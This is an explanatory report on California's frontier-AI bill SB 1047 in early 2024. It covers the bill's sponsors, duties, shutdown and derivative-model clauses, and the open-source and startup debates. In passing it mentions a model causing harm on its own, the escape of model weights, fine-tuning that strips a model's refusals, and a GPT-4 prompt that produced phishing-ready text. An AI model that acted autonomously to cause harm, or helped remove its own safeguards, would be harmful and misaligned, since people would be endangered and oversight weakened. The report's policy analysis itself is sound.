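# California's SB 1047 in its first months, February to July 2024: the bill, its sponsors and the open-source backlash

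## What was SB 1047, and who wrote it?

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time. In early 2024 they included OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Wiener aimed the bill at the next generation of models and a short list of catastrophes they might help someone cause.

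Before SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener published SB 294 in September 2023 as an "intent bill", which a legislator puts out to gather reactions and which cannot move through the normal process at that stage of the year. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from his office, described a framework with most of the later bill's parts. The size of a training run would trigger the duties. Developers would test for dangerous abilities, disclose how they planned to respond to warning signs, and be liable for foreseeable harm. Large cloud companies would check who their customers were, and the state would build a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

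SB 1047 turned that framework into full legislative text. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Scott Wiener's office gave Congress's inaction as a reason for a state to act first. It also printed endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field.

### The co-sponsors and the drafting

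In California the "author" of a bill is the legislator who carries it. A "co-sponsor" is an outside organisation that backs the bill and helps to shape it. In Congress the "sponsor" is the legislator, so the Californian term is easy to misread.

SB 1047 had three co-sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks. CAIS is best known for a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice is a youth organisation founded by Sneha Revanur. Economic Security California Action works on economic power and had different interests in the bill. Its announcement, *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024), led with CalCompute and put the safety rules second.

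Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, described the groups' role in writing the bill on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* in May 2024. He said that Wiener put out the intent bill and then asked the three groups to help flesh it out. They gave technical advice, he said, and Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. In August Calvin told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the groups had put "technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's intentions and that the senator was closely involved in the details himself.

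Critics were blunter about who wrote the bill. Brandon Gorrell (2024), in an article in the technology publication Pirate Wires, held that the Action Fund wrote it "in all but name". Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who had argued against the bill on the same podcast as Calvin, used the same phrase about CAIS and Hendrycks. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, neither Gorrell nor Ball produced a draft or a witness to the drafting. Both relied on Calvin's remark that CAIS had set up the Action Fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking it for help.

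Calvin had an obvious interest in presenting the senator as the one in charge. The intent bill, SB 294, is better evidence, because it predates the co-sponsorship and already has the broad design. Wiener's office named the Alignment Research Center, not CAIS, as the outside adviser in that release. CAIS may also have contributed, since Calvin's account doesn't say when Wiener and CAIS were first in contact. SB 294 lacked the detailed definitions and certification provisions, which were added during the months when, by Calvin's account, the co-sponsors were providing technical help. They probably drafted much of this detail. Co-sponsors in Sacramento ordinarily do such work, and it does not contradict Calvin's claim that Wiener's office made the final decisions.

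The origin of CalCompute is equally unclear. A supporter of the bill, writing on the blog Astral Codex Ten and relying partly on anonymous sources, credited Economic Security with the idea. But CalCompute was already in SB 294, and Wiener's office traced it at the time to a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud.

### How the early bill worked

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), fully describes the bill's 20 March version, which the committee heard on 2 April.

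The duties applied to developers of "covered models", which included any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had used the same threshold for federal reporting. Wiener's office estimated that the largest models at the time had used about 10^25, a tenth of that. The bill also covered any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model above the threshold. Wiener added this test because training was becoming more efficient and a fixed threshold would become outdated. The committee found the test unclear because nobody had settled who would choose the benchmarks. By June the bill had dropped the performance test and required a covered model to have cost at least $100 million to train, as well as exceeding the operations threshold.

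The next definition was "hazardous capability". A covered model had one if someone could use it to enable any of the following, in a way that would be significantly more difficult without such a model:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do $500 million of damage or more;
- damage on the same scale by a model acting on its own, in ways that would be a crime if a person did them;
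- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data). The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, thought the list was too narrow. It wanted the $500 million figures removed, arguing that a developer could hardly measure damage that precisely in early tests.

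Before training began, the developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or would come close to one. The determination had to include a safety margin and allow for later modification of the model, and the developer had to follow federal and state guidance and industry best practice in making it. If the developer could make the determination, it certified this to the state under penalty of perjury, and most of the remaining duties no longer applied.

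If the answer was no, the developer could still train the model, but first it had to protect the model against theft and misuse and build in the ability to shut it down fully. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that specified its tests, and name senior staff to make sure the company followed it. The developer could not start training while there was an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, would use the hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

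After training, the developer ran the tests in its protocol and could try again for a positive determination. If it still didn't qualify, it could release the model with reasonable safeguards, including terms for anyone who built derivative models on it, and some means of tracing harmful actions back to the model and its user. The same bar on unreasonable risk applied to release. After release, the developer had to carry out periodic reviews and provide an annual certificate of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. It also had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The June text defined these to include the theft or escape of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work.

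A developer that wrongly made a positive determination in good faith stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. This protection did not apply to unreasonable determinations, including those that overlooked a danger another developer of a comparable model or the US AI Safety Institute had already identified by the time of release.

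The bill also regulated companies that rent out computing power. Its rules covered clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster that size would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the bill required the operator to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and to keep the records for seven years. Both operators and developers had to publish uniform prices. Economic Security California Action had pressed for this, arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both the cloud and the large models and could favour their own partners.

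The bill would also create two public bodies. The Frontier Model Division, part of the state's Department of Technology, would receive the certificates, issue guidance, publish anonymised incident reports and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. CalCompute would give researchers and startups access to computing power that only large companies could afford. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the bill but commended CalCompute.

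The Attorney General would enforce the bill and could sue for an injunction, a full shutdown, deletion of the model and its weights, or damages for people harmed. These remedies were available only in response to actual harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed civil penalties separately, without that condition. The penalty could be up to 10 per cent of what the developer had spent on the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for a later one. For a model that cost $200 million excluding labour, the maximum penalty was $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

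### Certifying a model that does not exist yet

A coalition of industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the first step. It argued that developers can learn what a model can do only by training and testing it, so a law that barred training until they had made a safety determination would leave them in "a perpetual catch-22", unable to build frontier models at all.

The Judiciary Committee replied in April that the coalition had misread the bill. Developers had to determine *whether* they could make a positive finding, and they were allowed to conclude that they could not. The committee expected most developers to reach that conclusion, then put the safeguards in place and start training.

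The committee was right about the wording, and the claim that the bill made frontier training impossible is wrong. But the reply also revealed a weakness in the bill, because the determination before training did very little if nearly every developer would answer no.

Amendments during the spring made this step less demanding. By 5 June the bill called the resulting status a "limited duty exemption", and the developer needed only "reasonable assurance" that the model was safe, which the bill defined as less than full or practical certainty. Developers no longer had to seek the exemption before training, but they could claim it then if the planned model would be no more capable than one that manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than one that already had an exemption. This required them to forecast the model's performance, which was easier than having to show test results for a model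 they had not yet trained.

The Chamber kept up its objection regardless. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), quoted the catch-22 passage and agreed that the exemption put developers in an impossible position. This overstated the problem, since seeking the exemption was optional by then. The committee argued more convincingly that, because the whole bill rested on the premise that models above a certain size are inherently risky, it made little sense to let developers exempt some of them on their own certification.

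The committee's amendments abolished the exemption. This was not the relief the Chamber had wanted, because developers could no longer use the exemption to avoid the bill's duties. Every developer of a covered model would now have to write a safety protocol before training, assess before use or release whether the model could cause a critical harm, and certify its compliance each year. The committee also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The earlier text had used the word "refrain", which arguably meant only that they should try not to.

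### From the first hearing to the veto

The bill met almost no resistance in the Senate. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), the Judiciary Committee approved it by 9 votes to 0 on 2 April, and the Committee on Governmental Organization by 11 to 0 on 23 April. Wiener amended it on 20 March and three more times in April. The full Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1.

The Assembly's privacy committee heard the bill on 18 June. Besides ending the exemption, its amendments required outside audits from 2028, allowed the Frontier Model Division to adjust the computing thresholds from 2027, and placed the division under a new five-member board. They also dropped the term "hazardous capability" and rewrote the bill around the risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm".

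After further amendments, both houses passed the bill at the end of August. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto letter, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He then convened a working group on frontier models, and Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 relies on transparency, and mainly requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

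## Would the bill have ended open-source AI?

In this debate, an open-source model meant one whose weights anyone may download, modify and share. Meta's Llama models were the best-known American examples in 2024. Critics of SB 1047 often said that it would end such releases. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* mentions people on Twitter who thought the bill would ban open-source AI, or all AI.

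No version of the bill banned open-source AI. The text provided for an open-source advisory committee, which would write testing guidelines and look into tax credits for developers of open models too small to fall under the bill. The serious objection was about what the bill's safety duties would mean in practice for someone who publishes a model's weights.

### Ball's argument and Mowshowitz's reply

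In the week Wiener introduced the bill, Dean Ball argued that it would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models", possibly throughout the United States. He made the argument in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, an article in his newsletter Hyperdimensional.

Ball reasoned from the fact that anyone who holds a model's weights can change the model and disable its safety features. To make a positive safety determination, a developer had to "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability even after later modification. Ball thought no developer could do this for a model that strangers would be free to alter, least of all before training it. A developer who could not make the determination had to prevent people from using the model, or a derivative of it, to cause a critical harm, which Ball considered impossible once the weights were public.

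Ball illustrated the difficulty with GPT-4, a closed model that OpenAI had tested heavily. Posing in broken English as the IT director of a wastewater plant, he asked it for a message telling all staff to reset their passwords, and it wrote one. A hacker would only have to add a malicious link and fake the sender's address. Ball reasoned that if a closed model would do this, the developer of an open one could hardly rule out its model contributing to an attack on critical infrastructure, particularly because the result would depend on how well the plant had defended itself.

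The phishing example is weaker than it looks, because a capability was hazardous only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model, and criminals write convincing phishing emails without one. Ball also quoted the conditions for release without their opening words. The bill as introduced required developers to "implement reasonable safeguards and requirements" to prevent the harms. Without that phrase, the bill seems to require developers to succeed in preventing the harms, rather than to take reasonable steps.

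Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long weekly surveys of AI news, answered Ball in *On the Proposed California SB 1047*. He said Ball was imagining a standard that nobody was trying to apply, under which a product could never do harm. By his reading, the bill might cover at most three existing models, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude, all of which were closed. People who modified someone else's model were "fine by default", and most open models were modifications of that kind. He also argued that critics who said a safety test would ban open models were admitting that open models were unsafe and that nothing could fix this.

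Mowshowitz was right about the models of February 2024. Ball partly conceded the point in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, writing that he should have said "new open-source foundation models", meaning the large models that others build on. But he stressed that he was worried about the years to come. Open models had already caught up with GPT-3.5, and he expected them to catch up with GPT-4 too. The freedom to make derivatives would be worth little if nobody could lawfully release the next foundation model. Mowshowitz had partly conceded that open models might reach the frontier. "Maybe some will in the future", he wrote, and he named Meta and Mistral as companies that might then have to worry.

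The narrower claim concerns a future open model above the threshold. Whether the bill would have prevented its release depended on what the model could do, not just on its being large and open. If the developer tested the model, let outside experts fine-tune it in search of dangerous abilities, and found nothing close to a hazardous capability, it could certify the model and publish the weights.

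Now suppose the tests showed that the model gave real help with a biological weapon. A company that keeps its weights private can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Once it publishes them, it can do none of this, and other people can strip out any refusals trained into the model. It is hard to see which "reasonable safeguards" would have been enough. The bill barred releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of harm, including harm done through a derivative. Ball was very probably right that the bill would have prevented an open release of a model like this. Mowshowitz's reply didn't address this case, though a supporter could say the bill was meant to prevent such releases.

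The difficult cases would have been models whose tests were inconclusive. The developer had to rule out the danger, and no court had said what "reasonably exclude" required. The June wording, "reasonable assurance", was easier to satisfy. The cost threshold added on 5 June also removed one of Ball's worries, because the bill no longer covered a small team whose cheap model performed as well as frontier models.

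Some opponents also feared that companies like Meta would preemptively close their models to reduce their liability, Wu reported in *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, a Bloomberg Law article. They worried that startups that could not afford to train a model from scratch would then have nothing to build on.

### Who answers for a modified model

Much of that fear came from the bill's treatment of derivative models. In the February text, a derivative was any copy of a model, modified or not, or any combination of a model with other software. Only an "entirely independently trained" model fell outside the definition, so a fine-tuned model remained a derivative no matter how much it had been changed. On a plain reading, the original developer would have had to guard against the result even if someone else had downloaded the model and used more computing power to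 modify it than the developer had used to train it.

Ball found the wording ambiguous because a person who fine-tunes Llama has trained it independently of Meta but has not produced an independent model. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that judged the bill reasonable overall, also found the wording ambiguous and asked for a clearer definition.

Wiener promised to fix this. The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) said that a model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 per cent of the computing power used to train the original. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* quotes Mowshowitz's summary that above 25 per cent, "it becomes their responsibility, not yours". Below that, the original developer had done most of the work and remained responsible. Developers who let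 others fine-tune a model also had to give them enough information to tell whether they had exceeded that threshold.

On 18 June the Assembly's privacy committee replaced the 25 per cent limit with a fixed amount, 3×10^25 operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much computing became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties. For an original trained with 10^26 operations, the limit rose to 30 per cent of the computing used to train it. For one ten times larger it fell to 3 per cent, so the change favoured the makers of very large models. Few people who fine-tuned a model would come anywhere near the fixed amount. The committee estimated that the most advanced models of the time had taken roughly 10^25 operations to train. Reaching the limit would therefore have taken about three times as much computing as training one of those models from scratch.

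The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted its own rule, which would require the original developer to guarantee a model's safety through modifications amounting to nearly a third of the original training. The committee conceded in its analysis that "it is not clear that this is possible". It compared the amount of text used to train GPT-4 with the amount needed to change a model's behaviour. According to leaked specifications, which the committee warned might not be entirely reliable, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. OpenAI's own guide to fine-tuning states that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples. By the committee's estimate, that is roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of the GPT-4 figure.

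Jeremy Howard, who runs the research lab Answer.AI and co-wrote an influential early paper on fine-tuning language models, had a working example. Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, compared the Chinese model Qwen 2 with a version called Dolphin, which other developers had fine-tuned for about 0.03 per cent of the original training time. Qwen 2 called reports of detention camps in Xinjiang a complete lie. Dolphin said that China had detained an estimated one million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims. Under the 25 per cent rule, Howard noted, the developers of Qwen 2 would have been responsible for Dolphin's answers. (In practice the bill was concerned only with catastrophic harm, so these particular answers would not have mattered.)

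Both examples show that a little fine-tuning changes which requests a model refuses, but not that it can give a model instructions for making a weapon that the original lacked. This difference affects whether a developer could comply. A developer cannot foresee every modification, but it can remove the refusals itself, or hire experts to do so, and then test the model for dangerous information. The February text already called for this kind of test. In effect, the developer of an open model had to judge it as if it had no refusals. This standard is demanding, but a model without dangerous information could meet it.

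The committee's only remedy was the Frontier Model Division's power to revise the limit from 2027, which left 3×10^25 in place until then. The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that both houses passed in August added that fine-tuning created a new covered model only if it cost more than $10 million. The drafters put the same condition into the definition of a derivative, which, read literally, excluded every copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million, and so nearly all fine-tuned copies. This was probably a mistake, since the cheap modifications were the ones that had worried the committee. In August Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, was still asking for a division of responsibility that was "tailored and proportionate".

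### The shutdown clause

Critics called another provision a kill switch. Until a developer had made a positive safety determination, it had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the model. The February text defined this as stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers within the "custody, control, or possession of a person".

The words "a person" were the problem, because they could mean either the developer or anybody who had a copy. On the second reading, nobody could lawfully publish weights without a way to switch off every downloaded copy. Accountable AI's *SB 1047*, an article in a newsletter that favoured access to model weights, called the original language incompatible with open models for this reason. Mowshowitz had taken the narrower reading in February, which disappointed him. He wrote that a shutdown that reached only the developer's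 own machines would not work when people really needed one.

Wiener sided with the narrower reading. In *Wiener*, Transformer's news report on his plans for the bill, he said the provision applied only to models in the developer's possession and promised an amendment to make this clear. The 5 June text replaced "a person" with "a nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster", which ruled out the reading that Meta would need access to strangers' laptops.

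It also covered cloud companies, whose machines many people use to run open models. A second new sentence dealt with them by excluding any model obtained under "a license that was not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and that the parties had not separately negotiated. An open licence fits this description because the developer offers everyone the same terms and does not choose who accepts them. Cloud companies would therefore not have to be able to switch off customers' copies of open models.

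The California Chamber of Commerce called these exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and insufficient. It had a point about the drafting. Its letter, as the committee reproduced it, misquotes the sentence, with "created" in place of "granted".

On 18 June the committee replaced both sentences with a shorter definition. A full shutdown now meant stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so the developer's shutdown duty did not cover copies on other people's computers. The committee explained that developers could build the shutdown into the hardware they used rather than into the model. It wrote that open-source users could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would contain no immutable kill switch.

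The words "controlled by a developer" applied to derivatives but not to the covered model itself, so a cautious lawyer could still have asked whose covered model the clause meant. The August text fixed this with the wording "a covered model controlled by a developer".

The kill-switch objection was therefore reasonable in February, weak after 5 June and almost baseless after 18 June. Redrafting the shutdown clause could fix the problem because it only concerned whose machines the duty covered. In the same passage of its letter, the Chamber also complained that developers might be liable for downstream uses they could not control, which no change to that clause could resolve.

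### Regulating models or regulating their uses

Howard had raised this complaint in April in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, a submission to the bill's authors. He argued that a model is general-purpose software, and that its creator can no more ensure that nobody misuses it than the maker of a web browser or a word processor can. If the law made creators liable, he argued, only big businesses with large legal teams would make such tools. He thought that this would also reduce safety, because fewer outside experts could examine the models and find their faults. He wanted the state to regulate risky uses instead, in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

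Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, made the same objection after the Senate vote in May. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* he compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, he argued, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. There would be fewer guided bombs, but also no blenders or dialysis machines. Ng argued that safety is a property of the application, not the technology. He added that nobody knew how to stop people from fine-tuning away an open model's safety training, and that users regularly got round the safeguards of closed models too.

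Ng overstated the liability. The Attorney General could sue a developer for violating its duty under the bill to take reasonable precautions, but a harmful use was not in itself a violation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, discussing a later version of the bill in *In Support of SB 1047*, wrote that people could presumably already sue a company whose failure to take reasonable precautions led to a catastrophe. A law on motors with the bill's limits on size and harm would also not apply to makers of ordinary motors.

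The best answer to Ng, though, is that rules for applications depend on people being willing to obey them. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system will have it tested, but someone who wants to attack a power grid will ignore the rules, and the police may not find out until after the attack. If a model makes such attacks much easier, its developer may be the only party that a safety rule can influence in time.

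Howard came close to saying this himself on 17 June, when he proposed that the bill regulate "deployment", running a system that people can use, but not "release", publishing weights and code. Weights are a list of numbers, he argued, and do nothing until somebody builds them into a system. Developers can add monitoring, human oversight and other safeguards to a system, but not to a bare model. He told readers that the change would not harm safety. He also accepted Wiener's statement in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024) that he had designed the bill so that open-source developers could comply, but argued that they could not if it covered released models.

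Howard also claimed that the bill, as written, covered almost no large models. It defined an AI model as a system that infers how to generate outputs that can "influence physical or virtual environments". A base model, which has completed only its main training, just predicts missing words, so in his view it did not qualify. A court would probably have rejected this reading, because the bill set its threshold by the computing power used in training, and excluding the models with the most training would have defeated its purpose.

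Two days later, Howard (2024) published a correction, *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047*. He reported that the privacy committee had told him the wording came from AB 2885, a separate bill meant to give California's laws a single definition of "artificial intelligence". Its drafters had relied on definitions of AI systems, but SB 1047 applied the wording to models, so the mismatch Howard had found was a drafting error. The August text fixed this by using the definition for "artificial intelligence" in general, though it still regulated models.

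More importantly, Howard admitted in the correction that regulating systems "would not stop a bad actor from intentionally causing harm with the model". It would only stop well-meaning people from causing harm by accident. He saw a choice between control and access. The state could in effect ban the release of large models and leave direct access to the employees of big technology companies, or it could allow release and accept that both good and bad actors would make full use of them. He complained that no politician or sponsor had openly acknowledged this trade-off. That was a fair criticism of Wiener's letter, in which he promised open-source developers that they could comply but did not say what would happen to a model that failed its tests.

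After the June amendments, Ng criticized the bill again in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. He objected that the duties were too vague to follow, and quoted one that required protections against misuse and unsafe modification of "the covered model and all covered model derivatives …". He left out the words "controlled by the developer", which the committee had added to reassure people who publish weights. Ng had a stronger case when he warned that the Frontier Model Division could lower the fine-tuning limit and bring small teams under the bill. The committee had told the division to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards, but its text set no minimum cost for fine-tuned models. The bill gained a $10 million minimum only in August.

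## Would it have hurt startups or jailed developers, and who said so?

Few people outside Sacramento discussed SB 1047 in its first eleven weeks, though Wu reported that trade groups for the largest technology companies had opposed it since February. In late April critics began to attack it on X and Substack. In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, published in the magazine Asterisk, Mowshowitz found useful criticism, misreadings and "alarmist rhetoric with little tether to the bill" among the posts. By the end of June investors and startup founders had turned the posts into an organised campaign, claiming that the bill would crush small companies and could send developers to prison.

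### How the campaign grew

Brian Chau, one of the loudest early critics, ran an advocacy group called Alliance for the Future. Mowshowitz quoted a call to action in which the group warned that the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" and could jail developers "for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". The division would have had no such powers, because the bill left enforcement to the Attorney General. After the Senate vote, Chau argued more fully in his newsletter, From the New World, that the bill would entrench large AI companies and that its backers wanted to hold back AI research itself. His objection was mainly ideological, and his group neither developed AI nor invested in it.

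Wiener responded on 20 May with his open letter to the AI community. He blamed a "flurry of posts" for spreading inaccurate claims and called the talk of prison baseless. He conceded to critics that the wording might burden smaller developers and academics, and said he was considering changes to the definition of a covered model. He held a town hall ten days later.

The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta had launched, also came out against the bill in May. It later said that burdens on open models would limit startups' access to advanced AI and make them more dependent on proprietary systems. Its members had money at stake. Meta would have had to meet the bill's requirements for any Llama model that crossed the threshold. Other members included Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and the chipmakers AMD and Intel.

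Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, began campaigning against the bill in June. Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, said that the bill had "blindsided" founders and investors in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview the firm published on 19 June (Midha, 2024). He predicted that no rational founder would risk "jail time or financial ruin" to advance AI, and urged listeners to read the bill, phone their Assembly members and post on Twitter. The firm also set up a website against the bill and published an open letter about 24 June. Goldman (2024) quoted the firm's warning of a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses in the Fortune article *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*.

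Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organised a letter against the bill around 20 June, and about 140 AI startups signed it. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) quoted the letter's main argument, that responsibility for misuse should rest "with those who abuse these tools".

Both firms make money when the startups they back succeed. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and that its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. These investments gave the firm a reason to exaggerate the bill's danger to startups, but also some knowledge of what young companies can afford.

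Midha's complaint about being blindsided is hard to reconcile with the record. Wiener had published his outline in September 2023, and he said he had contacted Y Combinator that year, among the first people he asked for feedback. Midha also called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" that would favour large companies with armies of lawyers. Those companies' trade groups had opposed it from the start, so the companies probably hadn't wanted the bill, though it could still have hurt their smaller rivals more.

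Wiener wrote to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) on 1 July. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he called three claims false: that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, that the bill created new liability for startups, and that it would drive companies out of California. He complained that neither firm had sent him detailed amendments. Andreessen Horowitz replied by letter on 2 August.

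### Did the bill cover startups?

The worry about startups was strongest for the first definition of a covered model, because its performance clause could catch a small team with a cheap but capable model, as Dean Ball feared. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called the clause anti-competitive because a company that found a cheaper way to match the leaders would still face the same compliance costs. Mowshowitz replied that the number of operations was only a stand-in for advanced capabilities, so a model with those capabilities should face the same tests however its developer had trained it.

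That argument is sound on safety. But Mowshowitz also defended the bill by arguing that compliance would cost little compared with the computing, which does not hold for efficient models. A team that matched a $100 million model for $5 million would have to pay for much the same testing out of a far smaller budget. A limited duty exemption would have helped later teams, once others had shown that models of that class were safe, but it would have done less for a small team that was the first to build one. Because the clause fixed its standard at the 2024 level while training became cheaper, more small teams would have reached it every year.

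The amendments of 5 June met this objection in full by replacing the performance clause with the $100 million floor, which would rise with inflation. Midha was not satisfied. He asked, reasonably, whether the $100 million included data, researchers' salaries, failed training runs or the cost of a base model that somebody else had trained. The late text of the bill, which the policy archive AGORA holds as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, counted only the cost of computing, not salaries or data. It priced the computing at the average market price of cloud services and let the developer make a reasonable estimate.

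Other objections from the firm rested on mistakes. Midha's interviewer suggested that the bill's parameters would have made a 1990s Macintosh a national security threat. This confused a computer's speed with the total computation used to train a model. According to Andreessen Horowitz's own August letter, an iPhone 14 performs 15.8 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it would take about 200,000 years to reach 10^26 operations.

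In the same letter, Andreessen Horowitz argued that even early-stage AI startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training. Its evidence was that many, including several in its own portfolio, had raised more than that. But startups raise money to cover several years of work, not just the training of one model, and the bill would have covered a model only if its training also took more than 10^26 operations. Still, some venture-backed companies could have met both conditions, so Wiener was wrong to say flatly that the bill did not apply to startups, though it did not apply to small ones.

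The firm also mistakenly applied the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25 operations to models trained from scratch, and counted at least three existing models above it: Gemini Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. The threshold for these models was 10^26 operations, which no public model had reached, according to Wiener.

The firm was right that in early August the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. But the bill did set a minimum of 3×10^25 operations, which would cost $30 million if 10^26 operations cost $100 million. Most small companies could not afford that. The firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a review from the Washington think tank Brookings, traced this error to a misreading of the word "developer". The duties fell on whoever trained the original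 model or fine-tuned it with at least 3×10^25 operations.

Even after the amendments, the bill could affect startups it didn't regulate, especially if Meta closed the models they build on, as opponents feared. Andreessen Horowitz also warned that a startup could suddenly lose access to a model if the Attorney General had it shut down. That risk was small, because a shutdown order required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Meta withholding a model was more plausible, though nobody could say in advance how likely it was.

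Regulators could also change the operations threshold from 2027. "They could move the threshold up or down," Daniel Jeffries, the head of the startup Kentaurus AI, told Goldman. Andreessen Horowitz said the bill put no guardrails on this power, but the division had to consult academics, industry and open-source developers, and it could not lower the $100 million floor for newly trained models. The bill therefore threatened small companies only if they fine-tuned models, which Ng had warned about, and only until the August amendments.

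### Prison, perjury and lawsuits

The prison claim came from the bill's requirement that developers certify certain facts to the state, including their compliance with the law, under "penalty of perjury". According to the Y Combinator letter, this meant developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

Under California law, as Brookings explained, a person commits perjury only by willfully stating that something is true while knowing it is false. A company might have tested a model carefully, found no sign that it could help anyone make a biological weapon, and certified this. If a terrorist later used the model to make one, the certificate would have been wrong, but signing it would not have been perjury. If the tests had revealed the danger and an executive had signed a certificate denying it, that executive could have gone to prison. Breaking the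 bill's safety duties would otherwise have been a civil matter.

Chau cited the Senate Appropriations Committee, which had estimated that counties might pay hundreds of thousands of dollars in "increased incarceration costs relating to the expansion of felony perjury". The estimate confirms that the bill created a new way to commit a felony. But an honest mistake is not perjury, so the estimate does not support his claim that the state would "incarcerate developers who fail to predict" how people would use their models.

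Some critics made the better argument that the certificates dealt with the future. Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund, told Wu that perjury made sense for statements about the past, but that a developer could not know how a judge and jury would interpret a forecast of risk ten years later, when no case law existed. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that by July the certificate had to describe the "nature and magnitude" of the harms a model might reasonably cause, and argued that an officer who left out some remote disaster might face a criminal charge.

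An officer who had never thought of the disaster would not have lied about it. The case is harder when a company's staff disagree. Suppose one researcher warns in an email that a model is dangerous, the others think the tests show it is safe, and the chief technology officer signs. After a catastrophe, a prosecutor could present the email as proof that the officer knew. The officer would have a good defence, but might spend years making it. Brookings mentions warnings that an ambitious prosecutor could abuse the provision this way, although Mowshowitz noted that California had only a handful of perjury prosecutions in 2022.

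Andreessen Horowitz also predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. It cited research on financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions once disclosures passed a certain volume. Such over-disclosure is a more likely harm than prison, and it would also have weakened the bill as a safety measure.

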